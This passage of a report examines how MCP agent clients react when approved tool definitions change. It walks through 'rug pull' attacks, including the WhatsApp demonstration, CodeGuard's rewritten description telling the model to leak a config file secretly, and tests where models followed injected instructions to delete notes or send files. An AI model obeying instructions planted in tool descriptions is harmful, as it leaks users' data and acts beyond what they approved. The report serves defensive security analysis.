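# How agent clients respond when previously approved tool definitions change

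## How agents receive tool definitions and how users approve them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or editing a file. It takes each action through a tool, which it chooses based on little more than a short description. Often a third party writes that description and can change it at any time, even after the user has approved the tool. Agent products differ a good deal in how they handle the new description and the old approval.

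The common standard for connecting agents to outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software development kits (SDKs) close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). An MCP server is a program that supplies tools, and it may run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet. In everyday usage, the client is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. MCP's own documents call this application the "host" and use "client" for the connector that the host creates inside itself for each server, according to *MCPGuard* (2026), a study of MCP SDKs.

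To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a request named tools/list. The server answers with a list of tool definitions. Each has a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. Here is a small one, adapted from the weather example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools:

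```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a place",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["location"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The tool takes one text argument, "location", and the last line of the schema forbids any others. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model selects the tool and fills in the argument. The client then sends the server a tools/call request with the tool's name and "New York", the server runs its code, and the client passes the result back to the model. A definition can also carry annotations, such as a claim that the tool only reads data. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

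Server authors write the description for the model at least as much as for the user. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can decide when to call one, and it bases that decision largely on the description. The specification's design advice reflects this by saying that a server that keeps shopping baskets should state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take the limit into account. Suppose the weather server's description gains a second sentence, "Check this before suggesting any outdoor plan", while the code and input schema stay the same. The agent will probably start calling the tool in conversations where it never did before, and the server will start receiving the names of places that the user mentioned in passing.

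A tool's behaviour can also change while its definition stays the same, and a client that only compares definitions cannot detect this. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a database server. In version 0.22.2, a call changed the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five runs.

### Three kinds of permission

Users give permission at three levels, and products use the word "approve" for all of them.

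When a user trusts a server, the client can start a program or connect to a remote service. A local server can run arbitrary code on the user's machine, so the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, advises users to review the publisher and the configuration before starting one. If the configuration file is in a project folder, trusting the folder also counts as trusting the server, so VS Code's security guidance is to read such files first, including other people's changes to them. This trust applies to a publisher and a start-up command. If the command names a package without fixing its version, the next start may run a newer release with different tools, and the user's original decision still covers it.

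A standing approval lets later calls to a tool run without asking the user. As of November 2026, VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* said a user could approve an individual tool or tick a box to approve every tool from a server. GitLab's documentation describes a similar choice in a configuration file, where the user either lists approved tools by name or sets a single value that approves all current and future tools from the server. A user who sets the single value has agreed in advance to tools that haven't been written yet, so no later change can breach that agreement. A list of names is harder to interpret. A tool can keep its name while everything else about it changes, and whether the approval should still apply depends on what the user thought they were approving.

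Approval of a single tool call covers only that call. The user sees the tool's name and arguments, then accepts or declines. The approval doesn't carry over to later definitions, so a changed definition affects it less than any other kind of permission. However, a dialog that shows the arguments doesn't necessarily show the tool's description, so a user can confirm every call without learning that the description steering the model has changed. Some settings, such as VS Code's "Allow all", run every tool call without confirmation.

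The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends user consent for tool calls but does not require it. Its overview says that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool and that users "should" understand what a tool does before authorising it, but both words are in lower case, and under the specification's own convention such words are binding only in capitals. The capitalised rules say only that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call and that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. The overview also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. Client makers therefore decide how long an approval lasts and what ends it.

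### How a client learns of a change

When a server's tools change, it can notify the client by sending a tools/list_changed message. The message does not identify which tool changed or how, so the client has to send tools/list again to find out. As of November 2026, the Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools contained nothing about comparing a new definition with the old one or renewing an approval. Its advice to clients is to ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and to show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, whether or not the tool has changed. Under the specification, a client that fetches a rewritten definition and still applies an earlier "always allow" approval breaks no explicit rule about changed definitions.

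The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how clients receive notifications of tool changes. In earlier versions, beginning with the Model Context Protocol's first specification (2024), a server that supported the notification was supposed to send it without the client having to ask. The new protocol core is stateless, so each request stands alone; the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and of the opening handshake. To be notified, a client must now open a stream with a subscriptions/listen request and ask for tool changes specifically. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for these streams, servers must not send kinds of notification that the client has not requested, and a client that reconnects to a local server must subscribe again. Every tool list now also carries a freshness hint in milliseconds. A value of 300,000, for example, lets the client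 use its copy for five minutes, though the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* states that the server may change its tools sooner and that a notification makes the copy stale at once. A client that never subscribes can therefore use an old definition until the hint expires and still conform to the protocol. When it fetches the list again, it receives the current tools with no mark on the ones that have changed, so it can detect changes only by comparing the new list with a saved copy of the old one.

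### The warnings of April 2025

The possibility that a server might exploit this became widely known in the spring of 2025. On 1 April, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which warned about harmful instructions hidden in tool descriptions. The notification also described a "rug pull", in which a server changes a description after the client has approved it. It compared this to a known problem with package indexes, where an attacker uploads an innocent package and later modifies it. It recommended that clients show descriptions in full and pin them, for example by storing a checksum and verifying it before use.

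Six days later, Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent was connected to a legitimate server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered a single tool that returned a fact of the day. On the first launch, the tool had a harmless description, which the user saw and approved. On the second launch, the server supplied a different description under the same tool name, with instructions about the legitimate server's tool for sending messages. The agent followed them and sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen.

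The agent never had to call the redefined tool, because the attack only required the model to read the tool's description. The user did get a confirmation dialog for the WhatsApp message, but it showed an unfamiliar number and a short greeting, with the stolen text out of sight to the right. Invariant Labs did not give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how reliably. The researchers also wrote that some clients at the time showed tool descriptions at the start, but that clients did not notify users when a description changed.

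In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, published on 9 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that rug pulls can at least be prevented. He said clients should show users the initial tool descriptions and alert them if the descriptions change. He also suggested treating the specification's SHOULDs on human oversight as MUSTs. He was much less hopeful about the wider problem of models obeying text from untrusted sources, which Invariant Labs had just demonstrated. In a second experiment, its researchers got the agent to leak the user's contacts using only an incoming WhatsApp message. No tool definition changed, so an alert about changed descriptions would not have helped. Willison and Invariant Labs were describing the clients of early 2025, and their accounts of products are now out of date.

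### Ordinary updates and the four responses

Most changes to tool definitions are ordinary software updates rather than attacks. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) notes that new releases of MCP servers come out every few days. Across 604 releases of 39 public servers, it counted 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one sampled release to the next. The paper did not sort the changes by motive, so the count doesn't show what share were malicious. But the sample consists of official reference servers and heavily downloaded third-party ones, and the changes the paper examines closely look like routine development, such as a new option for a command or a new destination for results.

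An ordinary release can change a tool's behavior in ways that matter to the user. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* records that when a request to create a repository gave only a name, GitHub's MCP server created a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. The new default is surely safer, but it would surprise someone relying on the old one.

Tools can also change during a session. In the thread *MCP* on Cursor's user forum, a developer lists some harmless reasons: a server may show more tools after the user logs in, choose tools to suit the type of project, or withhold most tools until the agent requests them. Under the July 2026 revision, a tool list may still vary with the credentials that the client sends, but it may no longer change as a side effect of another request.

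A malicious change arrives the same way as any other: the server publishes a new definition and the client fetches it. Ameur and colleagues include both careless and hostile servers in their threat model because either can widen what a tool accepts. Neither the notification nor the tool list shows why the definition changed, so the client has to choose a response without knowing which kind of server it is dealing with. For example, the weather tool, for which the user has a standing approval, might gain an optional argument for a web address to which the server also sends the forecast.

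The client can load the new definition without telling the user. The model immediately sees the extra argument and can use it, and the client keeps allowing calls without asking the user again. The user now has a stale approval, which was given for an earlier definition but still applies to the new one. For most updates, the user would have wanted the calls to continue anyway.

The client can keep its old copy of a tool definition, either by design or because it never fetched the list again. The model then doesn't see any newly planted instruction, but the server is already running its new code. If an update had renamed "location", calls would start to fail. If the server still accepts the old form of a call, as GitHub's did, the effect may differ from what the old definition suggests.

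The client can also hold the change for review. It keeps using a snapshot, a stored copy of the definitions that someone has reviewed, until that person or an administrator accepts the update. This lets the reviewer read the new text before any model receives it. Reviewing takes someone's time, and until it is done the agent has all the problems of a stale definition.

Finally, the client can treat the standing approval as lapsed for the changed tool and ask the user again. If it asks as soon as it has fetched the list, the user can refuse before the model reads the new description. If it waits until the tool is next called, the model has already read the description. A client that waited would never have asked in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the attack did not require any call to the redefined tool.

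## What tests of current clients found

*SchemaCaps*, by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, reports the most direct test so far, with results dated 30 September 2026. The researchers built a server that changed one of its tools mid-session, then checked whether clients would treat the changed tool as still needing the user's approval.

The tool, read_file, began with a sandbox restriction, which confines a program to a walled-off area. Partway through the session, the server dropped the restriction and added a webhookUrl argument for a web address that can receive data. It kept the tool's name and description and sent a list-change notification. The client then fetched the list again and called the tool with a value that only the new schema allowed. This kind of change is a widening, because the tool now accepts arguments or values it did not accept before. Old calls usually keep working after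 a widening, so no error alerts the user.

Ameur and colleagues ran four products against this server, in six configurations. They judged the other four from source code or documentation.

| Product | Version | Evidence | Outcome when an approved tool's schema widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | 1.31.0 | Live run and source code | Sends the widened call without comparing definitions; the developer must opt in to hear of the change |
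| MCP Python SDK | 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Live run and source code | Sends the widened call; the notification reaches only a handler that the developer has written |
| Vercel AI SDK | ai 7.0.123, @ai-sdk/mcp 2.0.63 | Live run and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports that the tool has changed |
| VS Code (agent mode) | 1.139.1 | Source code | Approvals survive, because the tool's identifier comes from its name |
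| Claude Code | 2.1.285 | Documentation | Refreshes its list after a notification; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Not determinable: users approve each tool, but the documentation does not cover changes |
| Cursor | 3.22 | Documentation | Not determinable: asks by default and keeps an allowlist by name, but the documentation does not cover changes |
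| mcp-scan | 0.4.2 | Live run and source code | No warning, because it compares only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again after a tool's definition changed. Claude Desktop and Cursor are closed-source and their documentation describes no such check, so it is unknown whether they have one.

The six-out-of-six result is weaker than it sounds because Ameur and colleagues ran only four of the six products, and none of those four is an end-user application. Three are SDKs, which are libraries for developers, and the fourth is mcp-scan, a security scanner. The researchers did not run the two end-user applications, VS Code and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent). So the survey did not test what an application shows a user when a tool changes after the user has clicked "always allow".

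The VS Code result is still fairly good evidence. If the program stores an approval under an identifier derived from the tool's name, a new schema under the old name will match that approval unless a separate check prevents it. The Claude Code result is weaker because documentation can omit a warning or be out of date, and Ameur and colleagues caution that classifications based on it may differ from actual behaviour.

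The test also changed only the schema. This matters most for mcp-scan, which stored a hash of each tool's description. It missed a new argument for sending data to an outside address, but would have flagged a rewritten description. The two MCP SDKs would probably pass on a rewritten description silently, as they did the changed schema, because they left any reaction to the developer's code. In an application, a new description also reaches the model, which may object to it, and a schema-only test cannot detect that.

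In a separate demonstration, Ameur and colleagues widened tool definitions on a reporting and deployment server in four ways, one of which let a report go to an additional address. A scripted stand-in for the agent obeyed a planted instruction to use the new capability. When the client silently accepted every change, all four attacks succeeded. Because no language model took part, the result does not measure how often a real agent would obey.

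### Which clients had an approval to renew

Many clients don't ask for approval of tool calls by default, so they can't ask again when a tool's definition changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 popular open-source products, comprising 25 applications and 16 SDKs. An AI coding agent traced, in each product's source code, what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another vendor independently traced 20 of the products and reached the same outcome every time. By default, 32 of the 41 products had no approval step. These were all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications, including the coding assistant Cline, the chat application LibreChat and the workflow builder n8n.

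With those defaults, a changed tool leaves no stale approval, because the user never approved the tool's calls. The SDKs tested in *SchemaCaps* did not ask again after a definition changed because they do not ask for approval by default. The live runs also show that a developer who builds an approval step on top of one of these SDKs gets no comparison of old and new definitions by default.

Yao and colleagues checked part of their source reading with live runs. They asked agents to delete a note through a test server, and the coding agent opencode 1.19.5 and four SDKs did so without asking for confirmation. The team then hid an instruction to delete a second note in another tool's output and tested five low-cost models through the four SDKs. On the server with no confirmation mechanism, the models attempted the unwanted deletion 180 times and succeeded every time. The instruction came from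 a tool's output rather than a changed definition, but a model that followed the same instruction from a new description would have faced no additional checks.

Seven of the 41 products prompt before ordinary calls, including VS Code, Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent), Zed and Crush. In these, a call to a changed tool still brings up a dialog unless the user has given a standing approval. But VS Code doesn't prompt for tools annotated as read-only, and OpenAI's Codex CLI also uses annotations to decide whether to prompt. The server supplies these annotations, so it could presumably stop the prompts by publishing a new definition with a more reassuring annotation, even if the user had never clicked "always allow". Yao and colleagues did not change any definitions during their runs, so their data don't confirm this.

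### Runs in which the server changed after approval

One small experiment did change a tool description in end-user applications. *CodeGuard*, an undated post on a developer's personal site, describes a working MCP server that scans code for exposed passwords but also carries out an attack. After three normal uses, the server rewrote the description of its get_report tool to instruct the model to read Cursor's MCP configuration file, include the contents in its response and not mention this to the user. The developer tried it in Claude Desktop, Cursor and Cline.

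Claude Desktop and Cursor warned the user. Cline displayed the new description in its approval dialog without a warning, and the model did not follow the planted instruction. No client showed the user a comparison of the old and new descriptions or required a new approval because of the change.

The developer attributes the warnings to the models, which recognised the text as an attack. Claude Desktop's behaviour with its memory feature on supports this. It warned the user in a new conversation before any attack had begun, because it had stored what happened in the earlier one. A check that compared definitions would have found nothing at that point. The warnings also imply that the clients had already loaded the new description, since a model can only flag text it has received. Of the four possible responses, then, these clients probably loaded the change silently, and the model happened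 to catch it.

Relying on a model to flag suspicious text is a poor substitute for comparing a tool's new definition with the approved one. The planted text was an unusually obvious attack because it carried an "IMPORTANT" tag and asked for secrecy. A mild addition like the weather server's "Check this before suggesting any outdoor plan" would contain little for a model to flag.

*CodeGuard* also does not specify product versions, the number of runs, or whether the user had given a standing approval or was confirming each call. The Cline result may be out of date. Yao and colleagues found no default approval step in Cline in November 2026, so a user of that version would not see an approval dialog, or any description in it, without first changing the settings.

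Few benchmarks cover changes to tool definitions after approval. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) compared three MCP security benchmarks in April 2026. They found that neither MCPTox, which has 1,312 malicious test cases, nor MCP-SafetyBench covers such changes. They give the third, MCPSecBench, partial credit in their table but write in the text that no benchmark addresses these changes.

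*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks, including a "rug pull" in which a server behaved normally during its first interactions and then switched to stealing data. The February 2026 revision gives results for named products, with 15 runs per platform. The rug pull succeeded in 14 runs on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, 14 on Cursor 2.3.29 and 11 on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that the clients validate a server at the start and then trust it blindly.

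Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether clients such as Cursor ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes. A program operated the clients and handled their permission prompts, and a language model then judged whether the attack had achieved its goal. If Cursor had shown a new prompt after the switch, the program could have approved it and the run would still have counted as a successful attack. Yang and colleagues also describe the switch as a change in the server's behaviour, without specifying whether the tool's definition changed too. If only the code changed, a client that compared definitions perfectly would have scored just as badly.

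The refusals are equally weak evidence of whether clients check for changed definitions. In Yang and colleagues' example of Claude spotting the inconsistency, the user asks for the weather forecast for "README.md", and Claude declines because README.md is not a city. That answer is sensible, but it responds to an odd request and requires no knowledge of the tool's earlier definition.

They also repeated the attack with two add-on defences. One of them, MCIP, uses a second model to judge tool calls. With MCIP on, the attack failed in all 15 runs on Claude Desktop but succeeded in 12 of 15 on OpenAI's platform and all 15 on Cursor, in both cases one more than without it. A difference of one run is too small to mean anything, but the large contrast with Claude Desktop suggests that how well MCIP works can depend heavily on the client and model. All of these results are also ageing, since Cursor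 had reached version 3.22 by the end of September 2026.

### Malicious descriptions at first connection

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) is the broadest comparison of named clients, but its tests did not change any tool definitions after the client first connected and so did not cover changes after approval. The paper discusses such changes, known as rug pulls, only as background. In November 2025, the researchers tried four attacks on seven development tools. For each attack, they started a server whose tool was already malicious, connected the client, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and recorded what happened.

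Their results still help in judging what happens once a harmful description reaches the model, whether it arrived on the first day or in an update. Cursor 1.6.45 failed all four tests. In one, a tool for adding numbers had a hidden instruction to read two sensitive files and pass their contents in an extra argument called "sidenote". Cursor's model did so, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Claude Desktop 0.14.4 blocked three attacks and partly resisted the fourth, a tool that tried to log all other tool use. Cline 3.34.0 also blocked three, but it downloaded and ran a remote script when told to. The other four clients (Claude Code 2.0.25, Continue 1.2.10, Gemini CLI 0.9.0 and Langflow 1.7) never failed outright, but each let at least one attack partly through.

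One of the two files targeted in the "sidenote" test was Cursor's MCP configuration, which the *CodeGuard* server also targeted. Cursor disclosed the file in one experiment and warned the user in the other. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but Cursor can run several models, and Huang and colleagues found nothing in Cursor itself that detects planted instructions. A user who relies on the model to notice a bad update may therefore lose that protection by switching models, even if the client stays the same.

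The tests also rated clients on how much of a tool call's arguments a user could see. Only Cline rated "high". Cursor and Langflow rated "low", meaning that the dialog hid or cut off arguments, or made the user scroll a long way to find them. If a client asked for approval again after a tool changed but used a dialog like this, many users would approve the new tool without seeing what had changed.

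### Whether clients alert users

Writers on MCP security often say without qualification that clients do not alert users when a tool definition changes. Invariant Labs said this about the clients of April 2025, and its WhatsApp demonstration ran on Cursor, according to the security vendor PolicyLayer. Nearly a year later, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, repeated the claim about current clients, citing earlier work and reporting no new test.

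The accuracy of the claim depends on the product. It is true of the MCP SDK versions that Ameur and colleagues ran, and of Vercel's SDK unless the developer turns on the optional check. Source code supports it well for VS Code 1.139.1, but only documentation supports it for Claude Code 2.1.285. *CodeGuard* is the only experiment that tested it directly in Claude Desktop and Cursor. Users did get a warning, but it came from the model and was about the wording of the new description. None of these experiments covered a hosted web assistant, where an administrator may stand between the server and the user. It would be more accurate to claim that no one has yet shown a desktop or coding client that, by default, notifies the user that an approved tool's definition has changed.

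Some clients do ask again about a different kind of change, to the command that starts a server, but three popular coding agents did not when tested. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, examines the project files that tell a coding agent which servers to start. After a user had trusted a project folder and approved a server, Mindgard changed that server's start-up command. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all ran the new command without asking. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and OpenAI was concerned that repeated prompts would wear users out.

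Cursor once had the same weakness because it tied approval to the server's name. It released a fix after the security company Check Point Research reported the problem in 2025. Mindgard cites Cursor and VS Code as proof that asking users for approval again is practical. According to its documentation, VS Code requires users to confirm their trust when a server's configuration changes. But these prompts protect the configuration that starts or connects to a server. A remote server can rewrite all its tools without changing its address, and this kind of check will not detect the change.

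## When desktop and coding clients fetch the tool list again

A rewritten tool definition has no effect on the model until the client fetches the server's tool list again with a `tools/list` request. A client may do this when the application starts, when it reconnects to the server, when the server sends a list-change notification, when a cached copy expires, or when the user asks for a refresh. Clients differ in how much of their old copy they then replace, and the same client can handle one of these cases well and another badly.

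### Starting the application and reconnecting

A client that has just started usually has no tool list and must request one, so a restart is the most reliable way to get current definitions. Claude Code has an exception. According to Anthropic's MCP reference for Claude Code, as it stood on 22 November 2026, the program can save a remote server's tool list in a "discovery cache" and load it at the start of the next session. It then connects to the server only when the model first calls one of the server's tools. Until that call, the model works from the previous session's descriptions. The /mcp panel, where users manage their servers, shows the saved list's age and number of tools, but not whether the server has since changed its list. The cache requires version 2.1.221 or later. It was on by default before version 2.1.238, but is now off unless the user or a gradual rollout has turned it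 on.

VS Code also caches each server's tools, and its documentation describes a command that resets the cache. An easier option for server developers is to have VS Code watch the server's source files and restart the server when they change, as a user points out in *Refresh MCP Server via command*, a thread on Cursor's forum. This doesn't work for a remote server, whose source files are on someone else's machine.

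Reconnecting should work almost as well as restarting for refreshing the tool list. Claude Code sends tools/list after a server connects and retries up to three times if there is a network or server error. Users can reconnect a server manually from the /mcp panel. If a remote server disconnects mid-session, Claude Code tries to reconnect automatically up to five times, with a delay that starts at one second and doubles each time. A server could therefore probably trigger a new fetch by dropping its connection, without sending any notification.

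The list that reaches the model can be shorter than the one the server published. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a vendor's compilation of release notes, records that Claude Code read only the first page of a multi-page tool list until version 2.1.144, in May 2026, and silently dropped the rest. Claude Code has also cut off tool descriptions at 2 KB since March 2026. According to Anthropic's reference, it normally excludes a tool whose new input schema breaks the rules of Anthropic's API, but keeps the server's other tools. The model receives the names of the excluded tools and the reasons, but a user who doesn't ask it or read the server's log could mistake a faulty update for a removal.

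### List-change notifications

The code editor Zed used to load a server's tools only when the server started. In *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, Sørnes and Zubiaga make Zed respond to that notification by sending tools/list and reloading the server's tools. The handler writes one line to Zed's log and shows the user nothing. Sørnes and Zubiaga present the change as a convenience for developers, who no longer need to restart a server to try a new tool.

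Lin and Becker, in *feat(mcp): notifications support*, made a similar change to Crush, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. Crush keeps all MCP tools in a shared table. After a notification, it writes the server's current tools into the table by name, so a changed definition immediately replaces the old one. But nothing in the commit deletes tools that the server has dropped, so they stay available to the model. A later commit may have corrected this.

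The two coding agents also handle a failed fetch differently. In Lin and Becker's commit, Crush marks the server as in error and closes the connection. Claude Code keeps its existing tools until a later fetch succeeds, which the current MCP specification allows. Keeping them avoids interrupting the user over a brief network fault, but the model continues to use definitions that the server has just reported as out of date.

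Sources disagree on whether Claude Code acts on the notification at all. MintMCP says Claude Code has supported it since version 2.1.0, released on 7 January 2026. But in *MCP*, the Cursor forum thread on harmless reasons for changing tools, a developer reported that both Cursor's command-line client and Claude Code ignored it. The developer's test server started with one tool, trigger_refresh. When the model called it, the server added a second tool, hello_world, and sent the notification. In Cursor's client, hello_world stayed unavailable until the session restarted. The developer saw the same behaviour in Claude Code and reported it as Claude Code issue 62058. Seuros' *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* describes a similar failure, in which new tools appeared only after a manual reconnection, but the post is undated and may describe a version from before January.

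The forum report, number 62058, most likely dates from earlier in 2026, after Claude Code had gained support for the notification, because issue numbers rise over time and MintMCP lists issue 77704 as opened on 15 July 2026. Claude Code 2.1.211 came out on 15 July as well. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026) says this version introduced a way to query connected servers again when a tool list may be stale, for example because of a missed notification. A setting controls whether this feature is available. The feature reports which tools were added or removed, which doesn't cover a tool redefined under its old name.

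By 22 November, Anthropic's reference stated that Claude Code fetches the updated list when a notification arrives, with no need to reconnect. Current versions probably do act on notifications but can still miss them. The reference explains one way this happens. With servers on the July 2026 revision of MCP, Claude Code receives notifications over an open stream. If the stream keeps closing within ten seconds, Claude Code reopens it three times and then gives up for that connection. If the stream lasts longer before closing, as streams to serverless hosts often do, Claude Code reopens it up to five times in an hour and then waits about six hours. In the meantime, it keeps the last list it fetched. Anthropic can also use a remote setting to keep a particular server off the stream, so the same version of Claude Code may treat two servers differently.

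A reply in the *MCP* thread points out that fetching on every notification could cause a burst of requests if a server often changes its tools, because the specification set no minimum interval between fetches. The reply suggests fetching after the first notification and combining any others that follow closely.

The server's operator also chooses whether to send the notification. The operator can send it so that a new description takes effect in the middle of a conversation, or attract less attention by waiting for the next restart.

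### Timers and manual refreshes

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol includes a freshness hint for the tool list. Under the protocol's caching rules, a client should check the hint when it next needs the list and send a new request only if the hint has expired. It should not use the hint to poll in the background. It may fetch early if a call fails in a way that suggests a change, for example because the server rejects the arguments. Each page of a long list expires separately, so a client may temporarily hold a mixture of old and new definitions.

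Not every product follows these rules yet. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said on release day that support was still rolling out across Claude products.

Zapier, whose MCP server connects agents to other companies' apps, has a troubleshooting page for users whose newly added tools don't appear in their client. It gives a rough idea of the delays in practice. According to the page, Claude Desktop refreshes its list automatically within a few hours, but Zapier tells users to restart it instead of waiting. Slackbot, Slack's assistant, can keep its list for up to 24 hours. If reloading Slack doesn't help, the user has to clear its cache and restart. For Cursor and VS Code, Zapier recommends reloading the window or restarting the editor, and the page mentions no automatic refresh. If an editor does wait for a restart, the delay has no upper limit, and many developers leave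 their editor open for days.

These are a server maker's instructions, not measurements. The advice to restart Claude Desktop suggests that a notification doesn't reliably update it, though Zapier's server might not send one. Users had previously asked about Claude Desktop's missing support for these notifications in the GitHub discussion *Using notifications/tools/list_changed*.

Claude users can also manually refresh a connector, Anthropic's term for a server added through a Claude account. Wheelhouse, which offers a connector, tells its customers to open Claude's settings, find the connector and choose "Refresh tools list". They then see the available tools, grouped into those that only read data and those that write or delete it. Wheelhouse says it can usually refresh the list remotely, and that the manual steps are for when this fails. So the company that changed the tools will often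 also decide when its customers receive the changes.

A manual refresh doesn't always last. MintMCP describes a fault, first seen on 8 July 2026, in which claude.ai and Claude Desktop intermittently keep only the first 256 tools, in alphabetical order, across all of a user's custom remote connectors. Refreshing restores the full set for minutes to hours. If a user has two connectors, refreshing one can remove the other's tools. While this fault persists, a missing tool doesn't necessarily mean that the server removed it.

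### Cursor's stale tool lists

The fullest record of stale definitions comes from Cursor's user forum. In 2025, a user of version 1.2.1 reported in *MCP tool list only updates after manually toggling server off/on* that new tools appeared only after switching the server off and on. Later that year, a user of version 1.5.9 reported in *MCP's tool list changed not picked up* on a financial data server that lets the model turn on more groups of tools. The server recorded the change, but the new tools never appeared in Cursor.

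By June 2026, switching the server off and on had stopped working reliably too. In *Can't properly reload locally running MCP server*, a user of version 3.8.11 reported that it no longer made new tools appear. A staff member suggested reloading the editor window, the same remedy that Zapier recommends. That didn't work, and the staff member then confirmed that the tool list survives a window reload and that only quitting Cursor completely clears it. In *MCP Server doesn't update*, a user of version 3.9.16 asked what the "Reload MCP Server" button was for. Staff answered that it restarts the connection, which helps after a crash, but that Cursor keeps showing the list it had already loaded.

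The explanation came in *MCP server regression* (2026), a thread that the developer Chris Drake started about version 3.12.17. Drake assumed that Cursor was caching the server's answers by mistake and asked that it never cache them. A staff member replied that Cursor caches the tool list on purpose, and that the bug was that it didn't clear the cache when the user reconnects or reloads. The bug affected servers that Cursor reaches over a network connection, not programs that it starts itself.

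Staff first suggested that Drake's server send a list-change notification, which should have forced Cursor to fetch the list again. Drake tried this and found it no longer worked, although it had in most older versions. Staff logged that as a second regression. They had also suggested changing the server's address in the configuration file, for instance by adding a meaningless parameter, so that Cursor would treat the connection as new. But they later said only a full restart was reliable. Drake went back to version 3.11.25, the last in which tool changes worked.

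A user of version 3.17.8 then found part of the mechanism on disk. Cursor stores a descriptor file for each tool in a folder for the server. After a reconnection, it added files for new tools and updated existing ones, but it didn't delete the files of tools the server had withdrawn. The settings page and the model's catalogue kept showing those tools, even though the server's own list was correct. Staff said this fitted what they were seeing. The result resembles the flaw in Crush, which also picks up new and rewritten tools but not removals.

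This makes the cache a poor defence against a malicious update. Cursor 3.17.8 was updating existing files, so reconnecting would apparently have loaded a harmful new description under an old name. If the server's owner had withdrawn the tool because of a security problem, the model would have kept it until the user quit the program.

In August 2026, staff confirmed in *Feature Request* that Cursor had no control for clearing or refreshing tool definitions. As of 5 November, nobody had announced a fix in Drake's thread, though one of the newer versions Cursor had released by then may have included one. The reports are good evidence about the versions they name, because staff confirmed the main points, but they don't establish how Cursor behaves today.

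Cursor staff called the cached list a "snapshot", but unlike the reviewed snapshots that some hosted services keep, it has not been checked by anyone at Cursor or on the user's side. Nobody checks the new definitions before a restart loads them, either.

### Keeping tools fixed to save on processing

Cursor caches the tool list on purpose, but its staff didn't say why. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents that keeping tools unchanged during a conversation avoids the cost of processing the same text again.

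A model keeps no memory between requests, so the client sends the whole conversation each time, along with the instructions and tool definitions. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse its earlier processing up to the first point where the new request differs from the previous one. Tool definitions come near the beginning, so one altered word in a description can force the provider to process everything after it again, including a long conversation. The next reply is then slower and more expensive. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* tells developers who call its models directly what invalidates the cache.

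Claude Code usually avoids this by deferring tools, so the model searches for a tool's full definition when it needs it. According to Anthropic's page on prompt caching in Claude Code, as of 18 November 2026, the program then keeps the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation. If a server connects later, the model can find its tools through the search. Anthropic states this rule for servers that connect or disconnect mid-session. It is less clear what the model sees when a server rewrites a tool that the model has already looked up, because the old definition may still be earlier in the conversation.

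OpenAI's Codex CLI uses a similar method. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about the program on a personal site, says it adds new tool definitions at the end of the conversation so that the earlier part stays in the cache. He cites research in which keeping the beginning of the request stable raised the share of text served from the cache from 38.7% to 79.2%. Caching is therefore a reason not to rewrite the start of a request, but a client can still give the model a server's new definitions without waiting for the next restart.

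Cost also led Anthropic to give Claude Code something close to a consent step for changed tools. Plugins can include MCP servers. If a user reloads plugins mid-conversation and this would force the provider to reread the whole conversation, Claude Code shows a warning and doesn't apply the change until the user repeats the command with an extra option. The warning is meant to prevent an unexpected bill, not to check whether the new tools are safe, but it shows that a coding client can hold back a change to its tools and ask first.

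Resuming an old conversation can bring back old tool definitions for the same reason. When Claude Code loads tools in full at the start and a server is still connecting as the first request goes out, the request includes that server's definitions from the saved conversation. If the server has changed its tools since then, the model's first reply after resuming uses the old definitions.

### What a stale definition does

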